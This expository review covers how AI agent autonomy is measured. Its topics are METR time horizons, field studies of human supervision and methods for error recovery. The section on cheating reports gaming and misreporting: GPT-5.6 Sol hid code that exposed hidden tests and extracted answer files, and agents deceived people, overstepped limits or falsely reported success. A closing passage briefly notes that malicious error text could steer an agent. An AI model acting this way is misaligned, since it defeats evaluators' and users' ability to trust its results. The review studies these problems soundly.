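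Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. For a task of length $t$, the predicted chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both values to each agent's passes and failures.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The second figure determines $\beta$. For $p(25)$ to equal 0.8, $(25/120)^{\beta}$ must equal 0.25, which gives $\beta \approx 0.88$. An eight-hour task is four times as long as the 50% horizon, so the predicted success rate is

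$$p(480) = \frac{1}{1 + 4^{0.88}} \approx 0.23$$

The same curve predicts 94% success on five-minute tasks and 7% on 40-hour tasks. Ord's half-life model would give only 6% for the eight-hour task. The example is close to METR's first estimates for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

The curve has only two adjustable values, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent has improved on long tasks. The improvement flattens the whole curve, which lowers the predictions for short tasks even if the agent does them as well as before. An 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement of reliability.

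### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is for a person. It is often misread as the time an agent can run unattended, but the agent's running time does not enter the calculation. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go. One agent might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes, while another might run for two days and fail a task that takes a person ten minutes.

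A multi-hour task is also more than a series of short ones. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

An agent can succeed every time on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If those results held up over more runs, its pass^8 (the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task) would be at least a third on these tasks, compared with 0.4% for an agent with a 50% chance on every task.

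A 99% horizon would be more useful for unattended work, but METR has too few very short tasks to publish one.

### Fewer loops, more giving up

Like a pass rate, a time horizon doesn't show how much recovery a success involved. To learn more, Kwa and colleagues read a random sample of failed runs by two OpenAI models, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and the later reasoning model o1:

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
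|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Kwa and colleagues conclude that newer models are much better at adapting to mistakes, and that this is one of the main causes of longer horizons. The fall in repetition supports their view.

It is less clear that o1 was more prone to giving up. It solved more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, which any agent might give up on. The table also shows percentages of failed runs, not of all runs. If, for example, GPT-4 had failed 80% of its runs and o1 50%, GPT-4 would have given up early in 21% of all runs and o1 in 25%, a small difference. Repetition would still have fallen from 31% of all runs to 3%. With samples this small, the rise in giving up could also be partly chance.

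A fairer comparison would use tasks that both models failed, or count how often each model got past the same error. Both models are long out of date, and METR's sample cannot show whether current agents still give up early. GPT-6 Astra tends to leave expired logins to the user, which suggests that some still do.

### The newest estimates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The table adds two later estimates, one for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and one for GPT-5.6 Sol from a report by METR (2026) that June:

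| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |

The intervals for the last two models are so wide that the order of the three strongest is uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long they take people. Agents can now do most of the tasks, but to locate an agent's 50% point, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Without them, the curve has to extend beyond the data.

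When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The warning was still in place in August. These estimates do not cover models released since then, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

The long-run trend in time horizons is clearer than any one model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR now estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The earlier task suite gave 165 days for the same period, so even the estimated trend depends on the choice of tasks.

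### When cheating counts as success

An agent that cannot do a task may still get a passing score by exploiting how the task is scored, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers then examine the suspicious runs. METR normally marks cheating as failure, but undetected cheating still counts as success.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on this. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same simple harness. In some runs the agent hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

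| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reliable |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure is probably too harsh, since the agent might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the loophole. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. It would also overstate the agent's ability if the agent mostly cheated on tasks that it found too hard.

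METR judged from other tests and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, so the true figure is unlikely to be near 270 hours. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The problem extends beyond one model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes runs on long tasks that had appeared successful but in which agents hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. A pass on a long task can therefore look like successful recovery when the agent met an obstacle and bypassed the task.

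Better-designed tasks reduce cheating somewhat. When METR revised its task suite in January, it changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to hack or wrongly scored. But the rate of cheating also depends on the instructions, so two laboratories that test the same model on the same tasks with different instructions could get different time horizons.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, but most jobs are less orderly. An engineer who moves an online shop to a new server may have to do it while customers are placing orders, and the owner may never have said exactly what has to keep working.

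Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. They had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to search for information they needed, and silent failures create the same conditions.

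METR replies that performance improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. This is good evidence against the claim that progress is confined to tidy tasks, at least for models up to early 2025 and tasks as messy as these. But the horizon could still overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. If horizons on messy tasks were a quarter as long and doubled at the same rate, they would be two doublings behind, or almost nine months at the recent pace.

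Automatic scoring causes a similar problem. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. For example, new code for the shop's checkout might pass every test but be so badly organised that the shop's engineer would refuse to use it. METR gives the drop in results as one reason why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

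Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on METR's scale are far longer than those in figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, instead of using METR's own measurements of these models. That conversion could be well off, though probably not by a factor of 33. Internal work also differs from a test because people can step in, and some of their requests may be impossible.

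Horizons also differ between subjects. METR found similar exponential growth outside software, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A two-hour horizon on its software tasks therefore doesn't show how well an agent would handle network repair that takes a human two hours.

### Whose two hours?

METR times skilled people who have never seen the project they are working on. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters using a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

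If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take an insider between 7 and 24 minutes. METR says the horizon should be read as the work of a new hire or freelancer. That definition is reasonable, but it affects how useful the number is to an employer. If the shop's own engineer can fix the website in ten minutes, an agent that succeeds half the time on "two-hour" tasks may save very little.

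METR's choice to use only successful human attempts has the opposite effect and lowers the estimates. On the two suites that contain the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Those who failed might have needed much longer to finish, so the tasks may be longer than their official times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

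By the same analysis, if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error differed between long and short tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out, because METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks.

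### Too few long tasks

The horizons of the strongest models depend on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths in the original suite, so success on one or two more would lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 involve hacking puzzles or machine learning, which AI companies already train their models to do. The post argues that gains in these subjects may not carry over to others, though it doesn't accuse the companies of training for METR's test.

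METR responded to the shortage by increasing the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the estimates, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its central estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. The new tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

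The shortage is hard to fix because timing people is slow. If 50 tasks take 32 hours each, two attempts at every task would require 3,200 hours of specialists' work, and many of the attempts would fail.

### Are longer tasks always harder?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), using METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

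Their approach was to let the data determine how human time relates to difficulty. They write the odds of success for model $j$ on a task of length $t$ as

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

$\alpha_j$ is the model's ability, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. If $f$ is a straight line, this is METR's curve with the same slope for every model. Nguyen and Fithian let $f$ curve but never decrease. In a second version, they also used data on which models had solved each task to estimate a separate difficulty for that task, and they let related tasks be unusually hard or easy together.

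Difficulty for the models rose steadily with the time a task takes a person, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look equal on METR's chart.

The bent curve also predicts better than the straight-line version. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the groups of related tasks and tested it on the remaining fifth, and it did better on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates lie outside METR's original 95% intervals.

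The correction to the 50% horizon is smaller for current models because their 50% horizons are well above the flat region. Their 80% horizons may still be affected. The 80% horizon in the worked example was 25 minutes, and if success hardly changes between two and 30 minutes, a very small improvement could move it from one end of that range to the other.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs provide less evidence than they seem to. Six runs on one task provide much less evidence of a model's ability than six separate tests would. If every run were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task should have been all passes or all fails, but 83% were.

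In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that progress has been exponential. When they plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ directly, after rescaling, the result looked almost the same as METR's chart. They conclude that METR's chart may be a good measure of general ability on these tasks even where it is a poor measure of hours. They assume that the tasks are realistic and the human times accurate, so they don't address the objections about messy work and contractors. They also warn that longer tasks could contain another flat region, which METR's straight-line method would not detect.

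### Work that a program cannot score

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and write in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

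In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AI companies can train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a program can confirm are correct. This is much harder when success is vague or takes months to show.

METR's *Progress Report* found the same division earlier in the year. Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, such as recreating an existing program without seeing its code. They were much weaker when the work required strategic judgement. When recreating a program, an agent can compare its output with the original's and keep correcting mistakes until the two match. But if it designs a bad evaluation, it gets no error message and may find out only when a person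 reads the evaluation.

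## How much human help do agents receive in actual use?

METR measures time horizons with tests in which nobody helps the agent. If an agent in such a test stops to ask for a password, it gets no answer and will probably fail. At work, someone would send the password and the agent would continue. How often agents get this kind of help depends as much on the people as on the agent, so a test without people can't measure it. One shop owner might approve every command, while another leaves the same agent to do the same job over a weekend and doesn't check the website until Monday.

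People also mostly use AI where they expect it to succeed, as METR (2026) points out in an analysis of its own staff's work with agents. A high success rate in real use therefore doesn't show how well an agent would do on the jobs people keep for themselves.

### Measures from real work

Field studies use records of people working with agents. They can count several things, each with its own weakness:

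| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted running time | Time from when the agent starts work until it stops or someone stops it | A slow or stuck agent scores well |
| Approvals | Actions that a person allows before the agent takes them | The person may approve without reading |
| Interruptions | Times a person stops the agent while it is working | The person may simply have changed their mind |
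| Requests for clarification | Times the agent stops to ask something | The question may be unnecessary |
| Rework | Accepted work that someone later corrects or redoes | The correction may come days later and leave no record |

None of these measures recovery directly. The record shows one uninterrupted run if the shop's agent renews an expired token and finishes its upload, but also if the agent fails to notice that the registry stored only half the files. Rework would distinguish the two cases, but it is the hardest to count. METR analyzed each session separately, so it missed cases where someone undid the work between sessions or opened a new session to retry a failed job.

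Anthropic's usage study ends a turn when the agent stops working, whereas Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn as a sequence of interactions bounded by human input. Turn lengths from the two studies may not be comparable.

### Anthropic's study of its users

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. Claude Code provides whole sessions, but nearly all involve software. A sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents covers more kinds of work, but Anthropic could not link these calls into complete runs. Claude classified the data, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying conversations to check its classifications.

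The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

Experienced users supervised their agents differently from new ones:

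| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approval for its actions | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users both trusted the agent more and interrupted it more. Anthropic's explanation is that a new user who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the apparent increase in trust may just be people finding the setting that turns this off.

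Users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The comparison includes only people who signed up after September 19, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

A low interruption rate per turn can still mean frequent help. If a session has 20 turns and each has an independent 9% chance of an interruption, 85% of sessions will include at least one (1 − 0.91²⁰). At 5%, the figure is 64%.

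Not every interruption is a rescue, though. These were the most common reasons for stopping, on each side:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply a correction or missing technical context | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
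| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The first two reasons for interrupting, which are the ones that suggest the agent was in difficulty, account for about half of all interruptions. When agents stopped on their own, a third of the stops were to ask for diagnostic information or access. An agent that asks its user to run a test or supply a token is leaving part of the recovery to a person, and in an unattended evaluation the same request would probably end the run.

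Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that the agent may be asking at the wrong moments.

Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of customers' tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This need not contradict the previous finding, because a complex task involves many more actions between one question and the next. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved. This figure is probably too high, since manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but a person may also review the work later in a way that Anthropic cannot see.

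### What a longer run can mean

The 99.9th percentile of turn length could have doubled without any improvement in recovery, although an agent that recovers from more errors will run longer before it needs help. Users may have learned to leave the agent alone, or given it larger jobs. Slower work also lengthens a turn. Anthropic offers a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as fast, which would cut a 45-minute turn spent entirely on writing text to 18 minutes, with the same errors and repairs. Using several agents at once shortens turns too. DeployBench showed that an agent can also spend a long time waiting for a slow command or repeating one that fails.

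The increase stayed smooth when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that better models cannot be the only cause. That seems right, although users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out the effect of a better model.

Anthropic says that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th-percentile turn lasts about 42 minutes. Anthropic cites this contrast as part of its case but concedes that human working time and an agent's running time are not directly comparable. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so there might be no gap. Even if there is one, few people would leave an agent alone with tasks that it fails half the time.

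Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better recovery from errors would produce both changes. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and the staff were presumably also getting better at giving it instructions.

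### The time people spend supervising

Agents may also be interrupted less because people are watching them less closely. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. If a person who used to watch one agent now watches six, each agent will probably get fewer corrections, whether or not it makes fewer mistakes.

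Waiting for human input causes 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) interprets the study behind this figure as showing that agents spend more time waiting than working. A session that stays open all day may therefore contain only a few hours of autonomous work.

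METR's transcript analysis from February 2026 shows how hard it is to measure the time people spend working with an agent. It covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January. To estimate this time, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed a message. If someone typed at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:45, two windows would count, for a total of 20 minutes. The estimate would be the same whether the person spent the time between 9:07 and 9:45 reading the agent's code or away from the computer.

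A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same successful work without AI. Dividing that estimate by the time each person actually spent gave time-savings factors of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these as soft upper limits on the real gain, partly because people use agents for jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

The method called for the model to mark a request as failed, and give it no credit, if the user wrote "try again" or "that's wrong", but the model tended to count a request as successful when the user quit without complaining. The method also gave no credit for setting up agents, managing their sessions or fixing trivial bugs that they had introduced. An engineer working alone wouldn't have needed any of this work, so giving no credit for it makes sense when estimating time saved. But the time spent on preparation and correction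 isn't separated from the rest of the total, so the savings factor doesn't measure how much help the agents needed.

Running several agents at once makes the problem worse. The person with the largest savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents at a time, and the others averaged 1.05 to 1.52. In a separate experiment on developers' productivity, METR (2026) could not reliably measure how long people who used several agents at once spent on each task. Many developers also declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which removed some of the people who probably benefited most.

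For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), finished that month, METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. These figures describe what people and agents achieved together, so we can't tell from them how often people had to correct the agents.

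The finding most relevant to autonomy is that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. METR had earlier judged it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development (METR, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of the October assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

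### What a claim of autonomy should state

Preparation and rescue can make a project look far more autonomous than it was. Suppose the shop's owner announces that an agent moved the website to a new server in 60 hours over a weekend with no human help. A fuller account might look like this:

| What to state | What happened in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Help before the run | An engineer spent 14 hours writing tests, repairing an old installation script and creating accounts |
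| Help during the run | The server's disk filled up on Saturday night, and the engineer spent an hour clearing space and restarting the agent |
| Help after the run | The engineer spent five hours on Monday repairing the checkout |
| Permissions | The agent had full control of the new server but could only read the customer database |
| Number of attempts | Three earlier attempts failed, and the engineer rewrote the instructions after each |
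| Who judged the result | The owner, by loading the home page |

The engineer worked for 20 hours. If moving the website by hand would have taken 25 hours, the agent saved five hours of work, which is useful but much less impressive than 60 hours of unattended running. The engineer sent the agent no messages during the run, so a study that counted only messages and interruptions would record no help.

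Preparation is legitimate, and most good agents rely on it. The tests in this example would let the agent check its own work, as the Batfish verifier did in the network repair experiments. The owner needs to mention the tests, because another shop that gives the same agent the same instructions without them should expect a worse result. The owner should also mention the agent's permissions, because an agent that can replace any file on the server has more ways around an obstacle, and can do more damage, than one that can only upload a new version.

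The agent succeeded once in four tries. Because the engineer improved the instructions each time, even that 25% success rate is a poor estimate of how the agent would do on a first attempt at a new job.

The judge matters because agents often report success falsely, as they did in DeployBench and AnalysisBench. If the shop's owner had relied on the agent's closing summary or a glance at the home page, they would have learned about the broken checkout only when customers complained, and the agent's record would still show a weekend of work without help.

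## What makes agents recover better?

The engineer who moved the shop's website improved the agent's chances by writing tests before the run. Researchers have tried to improve recovery by changing how errors are shown to the model, what stays in the conversation afterwards, what the model has learned from earlier failures, and how its results are checked. The most helpful changes usually gave the agent a usable next step when something failed.

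### The same advice in different places

Woo and colleagues kept the wording of their advice constant and varied where it appeared. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size). Suppose the shop's agent tries to upload the website and the registry returns "503 Service Unavailable". The software that passes this error to the model could use any of five forms:

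| Form | Failed call and its error | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Kept | None |
| Advice in the error | Kept | At the end of the error message |
| Replacement | Deleted | In a note added to the user's request |
| New message | Kept | In a note in a new user message |
| Replacement in a new message | Deleted | In a note in a new user message |

The note describes the failed call, repeats its error, and gives advice. For a 503, the advice is always "This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

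When the software passed on a temporary error unchanged, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Moving the error into a note made the same five choose the right action almost every time.

But deleting the failed call also kept Llama-3.3-70B from stopping after errors it could not fix. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did not stop in any of 60 cases, even when the note added "Do not call any tool again." With a new user message after the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60. Woo and colleagues therefore chose to add a new message, which did about as well as deletion for the other models in artificial scenarios.

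They then built this form into the software that runs the model, where it had to recognise errors from their text. On ToolMaze, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for those with 32–70 billion. The smaller models improved most on temporary errors, with Qwen3-8B passing 43% of those tasks, up from 3%.

The software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, and usually gave none for the rest. An alternative that had the correct type for every error scored 17–19 points higher, even though it put its advice in the error message, which had worked less well in the earlier tests. Identifying errors correctly may therefore matter more than where the advice appears.

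The software produced no measurable gain on Loud/Quiet, the task set from Kraishan's study. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not change the final state of a long task. The software may also have had few problems to fix, since only missing tools clearly lowered recovery in Kraishan's runs, and it gives no advice about missing tools because it classes those errors as ambiguous.

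Woo and colleagues did not test payments or other actions that an agent should not repeat, and they recommend giving the retry advice only where a repeated call is known to be safe. They also warn that the note puts text from a tool into a user message, which carries more authority, so a malicious error message might steer the agent.

### Should failed attempts stay in the conversation?

Developers disagree about whether failed actions should stay in an agent's context. Yichao Ji, writing about the agent Manus in 2025, argued for keeping them so that the model has evidence of what failed and stops repeating it. Others recommend clearing a failed attempt before retrying, because models make more errors when it is still in the context.

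Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how a record of a failed call changes the chance that a model writes the same call again. The six models in the study are tiny, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For a failed call $a$ in a conversation $C$, Gumaan calculated

$$G = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C + \text{record of the failure})$$

If the record works as intended, the failed call becomes less likely and $G$ is positive. The average $G$ was negative for all six models. Among four possible calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

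When the models always chose the most likely next piece of text, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from 0%, and two of the six models never repeated it. The 54% figure is not the share of cases in which the models repeated the call.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been recorded. The call alone accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were mostly copying it. More detailed error messages made no measurable difference. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect, and stating only that the first attempt had failed worked about as well.

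Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 simulated office tasks:

| What happened after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Call and error kept | 31% | 42% |
| Call and error kept, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Call replaced by a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Call and error deleted | 80% | 33% |
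| Call and error kept, with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |

Deletion caused by far the most repeated calls. The model always chose the most likely text, so restoring the earlier conversation usually led it to make the same call again. Some randomness in its choices would reduce the repetition.

Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks. In one run with repeats blocked, the model kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The instruction not to repeat calls raised the number of solved tasks by four but had no clear effect on repetition, and Gumaan does not claim to know why it helped.

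The copying effect was weaker in the larger model of each family. If the trend continued, the effect would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out, so Gumaan rightly does not treat it as a prediction. The larger models in Kraishan's study repeated exactly the same call in under 2% of runs, which suggests that plain copying is a minor problem for them.

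The experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues is a better guide for stronger models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did better with a truthful note about an error than with a history that hid it. Agents in Recovery-Bench did best with no record of the failed attempts, but a weaker model had made those attempts. I would keep the record of an agent's own mistakes and add an accurate note about them.

### Reusing earlier repairs

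An agent that resolves a library conflict usually starts its next project with no memory of the repair. *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for installing software that can look up earlier repairs.

One of its records concerns Poetry, a program that installs the exact library versions a project lists. The record contains typical error phrases, advice not to bypass Poetry with another installer, and commands for inspecting the project and rerunning the installation. It also includes usage counts, which showed that the agent had retrieved the record 63 times, with 37 successes and 15 failures.

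When an installation fails, SetupX finds the ten best-matching records, favouring those that have worked before, and a model then selects three of them. The agent saves a snapshot of the machine before trying a fix. If the fix fails or causes problems several steps later, the agent can restore the snapshot.

With the Qwen3.5-plus model, SetupX correctly installed 92 of 100 Python projects when it had the records and 82 when it didn't. Claude Code installed 73 with the same model. Zhou and colleagues excluded all records that came from the 100 test projects, but the remaining records came from the same larger collection, so many of the problems were probably similar. They also report a single run per project, so some of the ten-point gain could be chance.

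Misleading records can cancel the benefit. When Zhou and colleagues added them and skipped the step in which a model selects the best three records, the agent installed 81 projects, about the same as with no records.

### Training on deliberately broken runs

Training can also teach a model to recover from errors. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained four open models on more than 50,000 simulated runs, about 80% of which contained failures. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries for the models to imitate. During a run, PALADIN also compares each error with more than 55 examples and applies the remedy for the closest match.

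Recovery for Gemma-3-12B rose from 23.75% to 89.68% (the abstract also gives 89.86%). But training was only part of the reason, as a comparison of recovery rates shows:

| Model | Original model | Critic with prepared remedies, no PALADIN training | Trained, no matching | Trained, with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
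| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

In the second column of results, another model reviewed each tool call and the agent could choose from a list of remedies. This setup beat training without matching for all four models, so much of the gain seems to come from having the right remedy available.

I think it is still unclear whether the gain extends to unseen kinds of failure. Vuddanti and colleagues report that PALADIN kept 95.2% of its recovery performance on tools it had not seen in training, but a new tool can fail in a familiar way. They also report results for errors that were not among the examples, but for all four models these recovery rates match the main results to the decimal place, which would be very unlikely in a separate test. GPT-5 both simulated the tools and graded the runs, which may favour models that learned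 from GPT-5's recoveries.

Chen and colleagues more directly compared training an agent with giving it guidance during the run, using retail tasks held out of training. The guidance listed alternative tools, rules for recovery and estimates of which errors the agent could overcome. Qwen3-4B completed 64.3% of the tasks when the tools worked and 20.1% when they failed. Guidance alone raised the 20.1% to 36.9%, training alone raised it to 26.4%, and both together raised it to 40.8%. Without guidance, the trained model gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool use, so little of what it had learned carried over.

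Some of the benefit of such training comes from practising the tasks rather than from exposure to failures. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, separated the two by training Qwen3-32B with and without simulated tool failures and confusing users. Averaged over six sets of tasks with similar disturbances, the original model succeeded in 21.5% of attempts, the version trained without disturbances in 27.5% and the version trained with them in 32.1%. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) reports a gain of similar size, 5.7 points in recovery rate, from training Qwen3-8B on the mistakes it was making at the time.

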